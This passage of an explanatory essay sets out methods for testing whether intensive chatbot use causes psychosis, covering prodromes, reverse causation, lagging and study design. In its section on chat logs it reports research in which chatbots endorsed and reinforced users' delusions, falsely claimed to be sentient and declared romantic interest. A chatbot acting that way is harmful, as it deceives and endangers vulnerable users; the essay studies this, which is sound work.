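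Studies that include only people with psychosis have a related problem. Bergson and colleagues found no significant difference in psychiatric history between patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis and patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes. But the study had no comparison group without psychosis, so this result doesn't rule out psychiatric history as a risk factor. Comparing later outcomes can also mislead. If chatbots had made some low-risk people ill, those patients might recover faster than the rest, and intensive use would seem to improve recovery.

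### When earlier illness changes the size of the effect

Earlier illness can be a confounder, a source of error to remove, but it may at the same time be an *effect modifier*, a trait that changes the size of an exposure's effect. If chatbots harm mainly people who have been ill before, that difference is a finding to report, and researchers should give the effect separately for people with and without a history of illness.

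The table covers the 105,000 intensive users in the invented million. If chatbots have no effect, these users have 39 first episodes a year. The other rows show what would happen if intensive use raised the incidence in different groups.

| Effect of intensive use | Episodes in people with earlier illness | Episodes in people without | Share with earlier illness | Episodes caused by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
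| None | 20 | 19 | 51% | 0 |
| Doubles incidence in everyone | 40 | 38 | 51% | 39 |
| Triples it only in people with earlier illness | 60 | 19 | 76% | 40 |
| Triples it only in people without | 20 | 57 | 26% | 38 |

The share of patients with an earlier illness is 51% both when chatbots are harmless and when they cause half of the episodes. It is highest when chatbots harm only vulnerable people. So we can't tell from this share whether chatbots are responsible without figures for people who did not fall ill.

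Researchers can also easily mistake an ordinary risk factor for an effect modifier. *Gone to Pot* cites a study of more than two million people in which the children of mothers with schizophrenia had 2.5 times the usual risk of cannabis-induced psychosis. These children also have a higher risk of psychosis without cannabis, and doctors may attribute some of those episodes to the drug, so the figure doesn't establish that cannabis is more dangerous to them. To find out, researchers have to compare users with non-users *within* each family-history group.

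The same relative risk can mean very different amounts of harm. If intensive use doubles everyone's incidence, it adds 200 episodes per 100,000 person-years among people with an earlier illness and 20 among the rest. A warning aimed at the first group could prevent ten times as many episodes per person who followed it as a warning aimed at the second.

### "They were ill anyway"

People who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis often point out that most of the patients were already ill. Nielsen and Osler add that vulnerable people may have sought out more intense conversations in the first place, though they do not conclude that chatbots are harmless. The argument that does reach this conclusion has three premises:

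1. Most people with AI-associated psychosis had an earlier psychiatric illness.
2. Such people would have become psychotic anyway.
3. Their illness led them to the chatbot, not the other way round.

The patients in the Vanderbilt cases had earlier illness. It is less certain that people affected elsewhere did, because a hospital's records contain mostly people who have needed treatment. "Earlier illness" is also a broad category, which can include someone who once took medication for anxiety but was not already psychotic.

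The second premise is the weakest. In the invented population, people with an earlier illness have ten times the usual incidence, yet 998 out of 1,000 have no first episode during the year. Even among people with established schizophrenia, many who relapse after weeks of sleepless chatting might otherwise have stayed well that year. If a chatbot triples the risk in a vulnerable group, two thirds of the episodes among the group's intensive users would not have happened that year without it.

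The third premise is plausible, and the survey by Buck and Maheux fits it. The premise is a good reason to distrust a crude comparison between intensive users and everyone else. But even if it is true, the chatbot could still have made the illness worse, as it might have with Daniel.

Ruling out harm from the chatbot would require showing that people with the same history fall ill just as often whether or not they use it intensively. A patient's lack of psychiatric history also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the illness. In the first row of the table, where chatbots harm nobody, 19 of the 39 people who fell ill had no earlier illness.

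## Checking whether the illness began before the heavy use

A patient with no psychiatric history may have been falling ill for months before the long chats began. Adjusting for past diagnoses doesn't account for this, because the developing illness hasn't been diagnosed yet. Researchers have to work out the order of events, which for psychosis means finding out when the prodrome began.

### How long a prodrome lasts

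In *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025) used software to search the medical notes of 1,545 patients in South London who had a first psychotic episode. About 85% had a psychotic symptom on record more than six months before the official onset, which was usually a diagnosis, a referral, a hospital admission or a first prescription. They ignored the last six months because symptoms noted then may belong to the episode itself. The median time from the first earlier symptom to the six-month cut-off was about 12 months, so that symptom typically appeared about a year and a half before onset.

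Milder signs start earlier. Arribas, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *A transdiagnostic prodrome for severe mental disorders*, searched records from the same hospital trust for any early sign, including low mood and drug use. The median time from the first sign to the six-month cut-off was 24 months for psychotic disorders and 26 for bipolar disorder. The first signs were mostly nonspecific, and every kind of symptom became more frequent as onset approached. Older studies, which interviewed patients afterwards, found prodromes lasting from one to 110 months before psychosis.

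These figures may not apply to everyone, because both London studies could include only people who had been in specialist care more than six months before their diagnosis. The 1,545 were about a third of first-episode patients. Someone who first sees a psychiatrist on the day of admission may well have had a prodrome, but it won't be on record.

Psychosis also begins before it is diagnosed. *Prodromal symptoms and the duration of untreated psychosis* reports that the median delay before treatment was 58 days in adults and 91 days in younger patients, and that a quarter of the adults waited 140 days or more. Chats from the month before a diagnosis may therefore come from someone who was already psychotic.

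### Why early symptoms could lead to long chats

Several common early changes give people a reason to talk to a chatbot. Someone who can't sleep is awake when their friends are not. Someone who is withdrawing from other people may still want to talk. Someone with a new preoccupation, such as bus timetables, wants to keep discussing it after friends have become bored or alarmed. Since symptoms tend to intensify before onset, chatbot use could climb in the same months. Daniel's hours of use would then rise steeply before his admission whether the chats caused his illness or resulted from it.

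The survey by Buck and Maheux shows the pattern this would produce. People who scored high for early psychotic symptoms were about as likely as low scorers to have ever used generative AI (90% versus 88%). Among users, however, high scorers were about twice as likely to use it several times a day (22% versus 10%) and to start six or more conversations on a day when they used a chatbot (18.0% versus 9.5%).

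Reverse causation and a harmful effect of heavy use both predict this pattern, in which frequent users score higher but people who have merely tried a chatbot score about the same as people who never have. Nearly everyone of that age has tried a chatbot, so early symptoms can't turn many more people into users, but they can turn occasional users into frequent ones. If instead only heavy use brings on symptoms, it will raise the scores of frequent users and not of people who have merely tried a chatbot.

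The participants' answers about strange beliefs are just as ambiguous. Among AI users, 24.1% of high scorers and 6.9% of low scorers agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them. Some may have believed in such messages before they used a chatbot, while others may have started believing in them through using one.

A high score is also not a diagnosis. More than a quarter of the 952 participants scored high, but at the rate Jongsma and colleagues found for 18-to-24-year-olds, a group that size would have about one first episode every two years. Most of the high scorers will never develop psychosis, so a study of who falls ill could give a different answer.

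### A relative risk of 3 from a harmless chatbot

A difference in use of about this size can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode during a study, and that chatbots have no effect on any of them. Suppose also that 10% of the people who stay well use a chatbot for more than two hours a day, while 25% of those who fall ill do so during their prodrome. The researchers record how much everyone used a chatbot just before the patients' diagnoses.

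| | Fall ill | Stay well | Total | Ill per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive use | 25 | 9,990 | 10,015 | 250 |
| Less use or none | 75 | 89,910 | 89,985 | 83 |

The relative risk is 3, and the same table could result from a chatbot that triples the risk. A larger study would not separate the two explanations, because it would produce the same estimate with a narrower confidence interval. Adjusting for family history or earlier diagnoses would not help either. Without the prodrome, ten of the 100 patients would have been intensive users, the same proportion as among everyone else. The other 15 became intensive users because they had begun to fall ill, and their background could have been the same as that of people who stayed well.

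### Ignoring recent use

Epidemiologists usually correct for this by ignoring recent exposure, a method called lagging. Researchers might classify people by how much they used a chatbot a year before the diagnosis. If every prodrome in the example lasted less than a year, only ten of the 100 patients would have been intensive users at that point. With ten cases among 10,000 intensive users and 90 among 90,000 other people, the relative risk would be 1 and the false association would disappear.

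The London records suggest that many prodromes last longer than a year. In the middle column of the next table, chatbots are still harmless, but 60% of the patients are in a prodrome one year before diagnosis, 40% two years before and 20% three years before. In the last column, early illness has no effect on chatbot use, but intensive use triples the risk for as long as it continues. Each year, half of the intensive users cut down and an equal number of other people take their place.

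| Time of the use that researchers count | Relative risk if chatbots are harmless | Relative risk if intensive use triples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Just before diagnosis | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One year before | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Two years before | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Three years before | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The association weakens in both columns. It weakens in one because fewer patients were in a prodrome, and in the other because fewer people had started the use that harmed them. A researcher who found a relative risk of 2 after a one-year lag could not tell from that result which column applied.

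A one-year lag completely hides a fast-acting effect if intensive use comes in short spells, so that use a year ago is unrelated to use today. Daniel began his long chats in March and was in hospital in May. A study with this lag would count him as a non-intensive user, even if the chats had caused his whole illness.

A relative risk near 1 after a lag is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are safe. A raised risk after a lag longer than almost any prodrome would be better evidence of harm, but chatbots are too new to allow such a long lag. For someone diagnosed in December 2026, a three-year lag would count only chatbot use before December 2023, which covers about the first year of ChatGPT and models that few people use now.

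The first symptoms are a better guide to when the illness began than the diagnosis. Researchers can ask patients and relatives when each change began and compare the answers, month by month, with the account's usage records. But a family that blames the chatbot may misremember the first odd behaviour as coming after the heavy use began. Records made at the time, such as sick notes or notes from a doctor's visit about insomnia, don't depend on what the family now believes.

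Whether the illness or the heavy use came first can also depend on how researchers define heavy use. Suppose Daniel's use first exceeded half an hour a day in early March, he first mentioned a secret pattern in late March, and his use first exceeded two hours a day in April. His heavy use began before the symptom if the threshold is half an hour, but after it if the threshold is two hours. Researchers should therefore report the result for more than one threshold.

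### Suicide attempts before an acne drug

Research on isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, shows how much the period before an exposure can matter. Doctors have prescribed the drug since the 1980s, and some reports associated it with depression and suicidal behaviour. Karolinska Institutet's *Severe acne increase the risk of suicide attempt* (2010) summarises a BMJ study by Anders Sundström and colleagues, who linked 5,756 Swedish patients to national records of hospital stays and deaths. Hospitals had admitted 128 of them after a suicide attempt.

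During treatment and the six months after it, the patients made 1.78 times as many attempts as expected for people of their age and sex. But the ratio was already 1.57 in the year before treatment, and attempts had been rising for some time before that, so the drug can't have caused those earlier attempts.

The ratio was only about 13% higher than in the year before treatment, and both estimates are imprecise. *Non-psychotropic medication and risk of suicide or attempted suicide* reports that Sundström and colleagues found no significant difference between patients' risk before treatment and their risk in the six months after it. They thought the acne was a more likely cause than the drug, but couldn't rule out some additional risk from treatment. *Risk of Suicide and Psychiatric Disorders Among Isotretinoin Users*, which pooled 24 studies of 1.6 million people, later found no increase in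 relative risk. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because doctors who knew of the warnings may have avoided prescribing the drug to patients who seemed at risk.

Strictly speaking, this is confounding rather than reverse causation, because worsening acne probably led to both the distress and the prescription, but the same check applies. For chatbots, researchers could count suicide attempts, psychotic relapses or prescriptions for sleeping pills in each month before people's use became intensive. If these were already rising, the heavy use did not start the rise. If they were flat for a year and then jumped once heavy use began, that would be evidence that the chatbot contributed. It would not be proof, since many people with early symptoms never see a doctor and their illness would not appear in the records.

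A study of first episodes of psychosis normally excludes anyone who has already had one, so the count before heavy use begins is zero by design. An increase afterwards would therefore not show that heavy use caused the illness. Researchers would have to look for milder problems in the months before heavy use began.

### Surveys that follow the same people

Surveying the same people twice can show whether distress comes before heavy use or after it. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Among pupils who were equally dependent on AI in spring, those who were more depressed at that time were more dependent in autumn. The standardised coefficient was 0.104, so one standard deviation more depression went with about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependence. The coefficient for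 spring dependence predicting autumn depression was 0.018, small enough to be chance. Results for anxiety were similar.

This is evidence for reverse causation, but it concerns a different technology. Both surveys began before ChatGPT's release, and the pupils' "AI" included voice assistants such as Siri. The dates are also puzzling, because Huang and colleagues say they showed the pupils a definition of AI that mentions ERNIE Bot, a chatbot Baidu did not release until 2023.

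The measure of dependence is another weakness. Anxious pupils may be quicker to agree with one of its five statements, "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", regardless of how much they use it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* warns against treating use and dependence as equivalent, because frequent use may be productive studying, while dependence may reflect insecurity. A study of dependence therefore can't establish the effects of hours of use.

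Two surveys half a year apart also cannot detect an effect that comes and goes within weeks, and Huang and colleagues suggest that any harm from dependence may last only a few days. With only two surveys, their model can also confuse lasting differences between pupils with an effect of depression on AI dependence, or the reverse. For example, a child with an unhappy home might be more depressed and rely more on AI in every school term, without either causing the other.

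The study by Huang and colleagues is too small to detect an effect on psychosis. Even at the adult rate, 3,843 people would have about one first episode a year. If AI made that one child ill and left the rest unaffected, the average depression score would hardly change. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* concludes that earlier symptoms predict later AI use more consistently than the reverse, but it cites this same study as its evidence. The conclusion is plausible for mild distress but has hardly been tested for severe illness.

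A more recent study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They report that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower well-being, mainly because people who use chatbots more spend less time with other people.

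The models relate well-being at the second survey to chatbot use at the *same* survey, after adjusting for both a year earlier, so "predicts" does not mean that the use came first. Time spent with other people was also measured only at the second survey. Suppose a participant loses her job in the tenth month, becomes unhappy, stops seeing her colleagues and spends her evenings on Character.AI. Her data would link heavy use to less company and lower well-being, although the chatbot caused neither.

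Intensity of use at the first survey had no significant direct association with later well-being (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.509). Early use could still have been harmful, because this figure excludes the association that ran through later use. If a harmful habit continued all year, its effect would show up mostly in that indirect association. The indirect association was also −0.03 and was statistically significant, but it depends on the comparison within the second survey.

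Drop-out adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the platform used to recruit them. The most intensive users were less likely than others to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it can't show what happened to people who became too ill to answer a survey.

Both studies needed more surveys, closer together. With monthly surveys, researchers could check whether a person's symptoms worsen before a month of unusually heavy use, after it, or both. They would also need to recruit people at high risk of psychosis, because a general sample contains too few people who fall ill.

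### What dated chat logs add

Chat logs record the order of events to the minute, without relying on anyone's memory. They show when the conversations moved into the night, and who first raised an idea and when. If Daniel wrote in his first long chat that the timetables contained a pattern, he did not get that idea from the chatbot. But if he had called the pattern a curiosity until the chatbot told him in April that it was a message meant for him, the more dangerous part of the belief came from the chatbot.

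A chat log starts when the person starts using that product, so if it contains no strange ideas in January, he may still have been discussing them elsewhere. He may also have deleted chats. Even if the chatbot introduced an idea, it may not have caused the illness.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether users and chatbots strengthen each other's delusional statements, a loop that Dohnány and colleagues had proposed and simulated. They analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Software labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model then predicted each label from the earlier ones, letting each message's influence fade over the following turns.

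The model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate influence on the chatbot, but that influence halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, and a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

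This is the best evidence so far that the chatbot does more than echo the user, but the method tests for prediction rather than causation. Mehta and colleagues point out that although a cause must come before its effect, an earlier event can help predict a later one without causing it. For example, a user who has not slept for two days may become more delusional with every message, whatever the chatbot replies.

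Errors in the labels could also make the chatbot appear to influence the user. When the software labelled a user's message as delusional, a majority of human raters agreed in only 67% of cases, and the software missed a fifth of the messages that they considered delusional. Because the chatbot replied to the full text, its reply can contain information about the user's state that the label missed. The reply can then help predict the user's next message even if the user ignored the reply. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error. How much of the apparent influence these errors explain is unknown.

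The logs also can't show how likely a chatbot user is to become delusional. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the 19 users' logs from the Human Line Project and from people who answered a survey because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. All 19 users were therefore selected for signs of delusion, and their logs would look the same whether such users were one in a thousand or one in a million. People whose chatbot had talked them out of a strange belief had little reason to take part.

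For the same reason, we can't tell from the logs which chatbot behaviour is dangerous. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. To tell whether this contributed to the delusions, we would need to know how often it happens to heavy users who stay well. Declarations of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues note that they could be a cause or a result of the heavy use.

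To estimate a risk, researchers would have to start collecting logs before they know who will fall ill. If 100,000 heavy users aged 18 to 24 agreed to share their logs for a year, about 44 would have a first psychotic episode at the usual rate for their age. Researchers could compare these people's logs from the months before diagnosis with logs from the same months of people who stayed well.

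## Comparing users with non-users

Following 100,000 heavy users for a year would show how many of them become psychotic, but not how many would have become psychotic with lighter use. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group. They can record people's chatbot use and follow them to see who becomes psychotic (a *cohort study*), or start with people who have become psychotic and look back at their chatbot use (a *case-control study*).

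### A cohort study of first episodes

Suppose researchers in Denmark could get both usage records and health records. A cohort study might then have five steps.

1. On 1 January 2027, they enrol everyone aged 18 to 35 who has never had a psychosis diagnosis.
2. They sort these people by average daily chatbot use over the previous three months. More than two hours counts as intensive use, and less than half an hour puts someone in the comparison group.
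3. Follow-up starts that day for both groups. It ends for each person at a first psychotic episode, death or emigration, or at the end of 2029.
4. The health registers show every new psychosis diagnosis. Two psychiatrists who don't know how much the patient used a chatbot read the notes and decide whether this was a first episode and when the symptoms began.
5. The researchers divide each group's episodes by its person-years and compare the two rates, adjusting for earlier illness and other confounders and checking whether the result survives when they ignore recent use.

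The psychiatrists in step 4 can judge only patients who reach a doctor, so their review does not correct for worried families who bring heavy users to hospital sooner.

### A case-control study of first episodes

In a case-control study, the researchers would instead enrol every patient in one region who has a first episode during a year. For each patient, they would pick perhaps four *controls*, people of the same age and sex from the region's population register who have not had an episode. The researchers would then find out how much each patient and control used a chatbot during the same months.

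This design can give the relative risk of psychosis. It cannot give the incidence, because the researchers chose how many healthy people to include. In the first invented table, a million adults had 330 first episodes, 60 of them among the intensive users, the 10% who used a chatbot for more than two hours a day. Suppose researchers study those 330 patients and 1,320 controls, and 132 of the controls are intensive users. The odds of intensive use are 60/270 among the patients and 132/1,188 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, the same as the relative risk in the whole million.

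The 95% confidence interval from these 1,650 people runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, only a little wider than the interval of about 1.5 to 2.6 from following the whole million. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of patients, and both studies include all of them.

### How many people each design needs

A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the effect is real. The table shows what a cohort study and a case-control study would each need to reach that power. The cohort figures are based on two groups of equal size and an assumed incidence of 26.6 per 100,000 person-years in the comparison group. The case-control figures are based on four controls per patient, with 10% of controls assumed to be intensive users.

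| True relative risk | Cohort: first episodes | Cohort: person-years | Case-control: patients | Case-control: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 49,000 | 55 | 220 |
| 2 | 65 | 160,000 | 165 | 660 |
| 1.5 | 190 | 570,000 | 550 | 2,200 |
| 1.2 | 940 | 3.2 million | 3,000 | 12,000 |

To detect a doubled risk, a cohort study needs about 65 cases, which means following 80,000 intensive users and 80,000 other people for a year. If researchers enrolled people regardless of how much they used chatbots, and only 10% were intensive users, they would need at least 400,000 person-years. Studying people at higher risk reduces the total. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, whose incidence is 44.2 per 100,000, about 98,000 person-years split equally between the two groups would be enough. Detecting a doubled risk of suicide, which has an incidence of about 12 per 100,000, would take about 360,000 person-years.

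No research team could interview that many people regularly about their chatbot use. A case-control study avoids the problem because it leaves out nearly all the people who stay well. If the Central Denmark Region has 300 first episodes a year, as assumed earlier, it alone would supply 165 patients in about seven months.

A relative risk of 1.2 is much harder to detect. Collecting 3,000 patients from the same region would take ten years, during which chatbots would change many times. A cohort based on company logs could be large enough, since 3.2 million people are less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But a large sample does not remove confounding, which could produce a relative risk of 1.2 by itself.

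### Choosing the controls

Controls should show how common intensive use is in the population the patients came from. Other psychiatric patients are the easiest to recruit, but they may use chatbots more than average. In the example above, 18% of the patients with psychosis were intensive users. If 18% of patients with anxiety were too, a study that used them as controls would find a relative risk of 1 and miss the doubled risk. Recruiting controls through an online advertisement could cause the same error, because people who spend more time online are more likely to see it.

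A random sample from a population register is better if most of the people invited take part. Researchers also have to ask patients and controls about their use over the same period. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a third between February and September 2026, so asking patients about their use in February and controls about theirs in September would overstate the controls' use.

### Patients who have read about AI psychosis

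Patients who have read about AI psychosis have a reason to search their memories for long chats that healthy controls lack. Suppose chatbots are harmless and 10% of each group used them intensively. If 90% of the intensive users among the patients report it but only 60% of those among the controls do, the researchers will record intensive use in 9% of patients and 6% of controls, which gives a relative risk of about 1.5.

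Researchers can avoid this *recall bias* by relying on usage records. If they have only interviews, they can reduce it by asking everyone about many activities, such as gaming, poker and social media, without saying which one the study is about.

### When almost everyone uses a chatbot

Non-users are becoming rare. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, about nine in ten Americans aged 18 to 25 had used generative AI. The few who had not may differ from users in ways that affect their risk of psychosis. Parikh and colleagues report that 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. They also distinguish personal exposure, such as talking to a chatbot, from "ambient" exposure, such as seeing a news feed arranged by an algorithm. People who never use a chatbot can still have a lot of ambient exposure.

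Company logs leave out non-users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. The omission is a serious problem for measuring the effect of using a chatbot at all. It matters less for measuring the effect of heavy use, because people who use a chatbot for ten minutes a day can serve as the comparison group, and they probably resemble heavy users more closely than non-users do. However, if even ten minutes a day raised the risk, this comparison would understate the total harm.

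### Writing down the trial first

Many errors in cohort studies come from decisions that would be impossible in an experiment. *Target trial emulation* is a way to avoid them. Researchers first write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who may enter, what each group does, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. They then imitate that trial as closely as possible with existing records. They cannot imitate random assignment, so they adjust for confounders instead.

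Researchers can easily start follow-up at the wrong time. Suppose they look back at the records for 2026 and define intensive users as people who used a chatbot for more than two hours a day for at least three months before any episode. Someone who began such use in January and had a first episode in February would go into the comparison group, so nobody in the intensive group could have an episode in their first three months of use. If 100,000 people began intensive use in January, 900,000 did not, and everyone's true annual incidence was 30 per 100,000, the researchers would find an incidence of 22.5 among intensive users and about 31 among the rest, and a harmless chatbot would seem to prevent about a quarter of episodes. This could not happen in a trial, because each person joins a group on the day follow-up starts.

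Parikh and colleagues recommend target trial emulation for research on AI and health. They also outline a study of chatbots and depression that shares many parts with an emulated trial, though they do not present it as one. Researchers would enrol adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never had a depression diagnosis and measure their chatbot use for 12 months with questionnaires and phone logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, social and economic background, social media use and peer relationships, using methods for an exposure that varies over time.

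Parikh and colleagues name four main obstacles. "Daily use" changes meaning when platforms change, and the chatbot itself may change between measurements. Time spent with a chatbot replaces other activities, and losing those activities may cause the harm. Adolescents who are prone to depression may also seek out chatbots for support. Logs would not solve this last problem, because they would accurately record the resulting heavy use but not the reason for it.

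*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) is such an emulation for depression in adults. It used three waves of an American survey, held between June 2024 and January 2025. In the first wave, 15% of the 19,099 adults used generative AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, the change in their depression scores was 0.18 points lower than other people's on the 27-point scale (95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher).

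The same group's earlier survey measured everyone only once and found scores about one point higher among daily users than among people who never used AI. The new study counts less frequent users as exposed, so the two are not directly comparable, but an average effect as large as one point now looks unlikely. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, Perlis and colleagues think confounding may have produced the earlier association.

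But only 16.3% of participants returned for follow-up, and anyone who became seriously ill may have been less likely to return. The average could also hide severe harm to a few people. If the scores of 1% of frequent users worsened by ten points and nobody else's changed, the average would rise by only 0.1. Perlis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people. The study is also far too small to detect an effect on psychosis, with only 3,109 people at follow-up.

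### Companion users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared users with non-users through existing Reddit posts. They collected the posts of people who wrote about "my Replika", a chatbot that users treat as a friend or partner, and counted each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of their exposure. They then used software to detect language associated with loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and other states in everything the person wrote on Reddit during the year before and the year after that date.

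The three comparison groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in forums about films and cute animals. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they posted, which words they used and how distressed they had sounded in the first year. They then compared people with similar estimates. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two groups.

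Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any measured trait from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23, just under the limit of 0.25 that Yuan and colleagues used, though many researchers prefer a limit of 0.1. Yuan and colleagues also compared how much each group changed between the two years, which removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stays constant.

After their first Replika post, users' language showed signs of suicidal thoughts 28% to 52% more often than that of the matched groups, and signs of loneliness 63% to 106% more often. Signs of depression were 15% more common than among the film and animal fans, but slightly less common than among people who posted about voice assistants, though the second difference could be due to chance.

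Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that events in people's lives could explain the changes. One of the 18 companion users they interviewed had lost his girlfriend and chatted with a celebrity character who reminded him of her. A bereavement like that can lead someone both to use an AI companion and to post about grief and loneliness, and matching on the previous year's posts would not account for it.

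Dating first use from a person's first post causes another problem, because people may have used the chatbot long before they posted, and may post because something has gone wrong. In early 2023, for example, Replika's maker abruptly removed the chatbot's erotic roleplay, which distressed many users. Someone who first posted that week might have used Replika happily for a year. The comparison would then count their distress over losing a companion as an effect of having one.

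The year before the first Replika post also contains no posts in Replika forums, by definition, while the year after contains at least one. If the analysis included those posts, a sentence such as "my Replika helps when I'm lonely" could count as a rise in loneliness. Even without these problems, the study measures language rather than diagnoses, and it too has far too few people to detect an effect on psychosis.

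### Narcolepsy after a flu vaccine

Research on Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic, shows that comparisons of this kind can confirm a rare harm. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* reports 54 new diagnoses of narcolepsy, a disorder that causes overwhelming daytime sleepiness, among children under 17 in Finland in 2010. At the rate of the previous eight years, there would have been about three. The rate among adults had not changed.

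Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues then ran a cohort study of all 915,854 people living in Finland who were born from 1991 to 2005 (*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, 2012). Three quarters of them had received the vaccine. The researchers linked vaccination records to hospital records by personal identity code and counted each child as unvaccinated until the day of the injection. Two specialists reviewed the notes of all 71 children with a new diagnosis and confirmed 67 of the diagnoses.

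The main analysis included 46 cases among vaccinated children and 7 among unvaccinated ones. The incidence was 9.0 per 100,000 person-years after vaccination and 0.7 without it, a relative risk of 12.7 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8).

Publicity could have distorted this result. On 16 August 2010, the Swedish authorities announced a possible link to the vaccine, and the average wait in Finland between a child's referral and diagnosis then fell from 122 days to 42. Nohynek and colleagues therefore ended their main analysis on 15 August. They also dated each illness from the first time a nurse or doctor recorded the child's sleepiness, since parents who had heard the news might misremember the illness as starting after the injection.

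They then repeated the analysis with other dates. One version ended on 22 February 2010, the day one of the researchers first suggested to colleagues that a case might be linked to the influenza virus. The increase remained statistically significant in every version except one, which ended on that day and used the date of diagnosis. Few affected children had been diagnosed by then.

The size of the estimate depended on the choice of onset date. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* describes a pooled analysis of studies from several countries. For children and adolescents, the relative risk was 14.3 when researchers dated onset from the start of symptoms, 9.7 from the first medical contact and 5.0 from the diagnosis. Recall bias may have inflated the first figure, but even the lowest is far above 1.

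If doctors had become better at spotting narcolepsy, or if the influenza virus had caused the increase, cases should have risen among unvaccinated children too. Between the start of the campaign and the publicity, the 227,288 children who remained unvaccinated had one case. The old rate would have produced about two cases, and the rate among vaccinated children about 21.

Nohynek and colleagues found it "perplexing" that no similar increase had appeared in the United Kingdom. But according to *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, a study in English sleep centres found that vaccinated people under 19 had 14 times the risk of narcolepsy. The lack of an obvious rise in routine reports had not meant that the vaccine was safe.

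A study of chatbots could copy much of this. It could use logs from before mid-2025, when press reports of AI psychosis multiplied, and end follow-up by then, although the result would apply to older models. But the Finnish researchers had three advantages. Narcolepsy is far rarer than psychosis, so the extra cases were easier to notice. Vaccination happens on a recorded day, while chatbot use varies from week to week. And the association was so strong that a hidden confounder could explain it only if it was associated with both vaccination and narcolepsy by a factor of about 25. For a relative risk of 2, a factor of 3.4 would be enough.

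### Linking usage to health records

A chatbot account usually has an email address or phone number, but no equivalent of Finland's identity code. To link chatbot use to health records, a company could send a national statistics office these contact details and each user's daily minutes of use, but no chat text. The office would match the users to their health records, remove their names and let researchers analyse the data on its own computers, without showing the company any diagnoses.

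European law gives health data special protection, so such a project would need either each user's consent or a legal exemption for research. Asking for consent can bias the result, because suspicion is a common early symptom of psychosis. If suspicious people refuse at the same rate however much they use chatbots, the study only loses statistical power. But someone whose delusions concern the chatbot may be especially unwilling to share its logs. If half of the future patients among intensive users refused for this reason and nobody else did, a true relative risk of 2 would be measured as 1. People who are well may also object. One companion user told Yuan and colleagues that he "didn't want anything traceable".

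Companies would also have to agree, and they currently control the data needed to study their own products. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require companies to share data, with independent audits and privacy safeguards. They also note that in early 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which brings users' medical records into the chatbot. OpenAI may already hold both usage data and diagnoses for some people, but those who choose to connect their records are unlikely to be typical.

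A case-control study needs much less cooperation. Researchers could detect a doubled risk if 165 patients and 660 controls each downloaded their own chat history and shared it. No cohort or case-control study of chatbots and first-episode psychosis appears to be under way, but two related projects are. In London, *South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes an approved search, led by Hamilton Morrin, of anonymised records. It will count mentions of chatbots and review some psychosis patients' notes for signs that chatbot use brought on or worsened their symptoms. Like the Danish and Vanderbilt searches, it depends on what clinicians wrote down.

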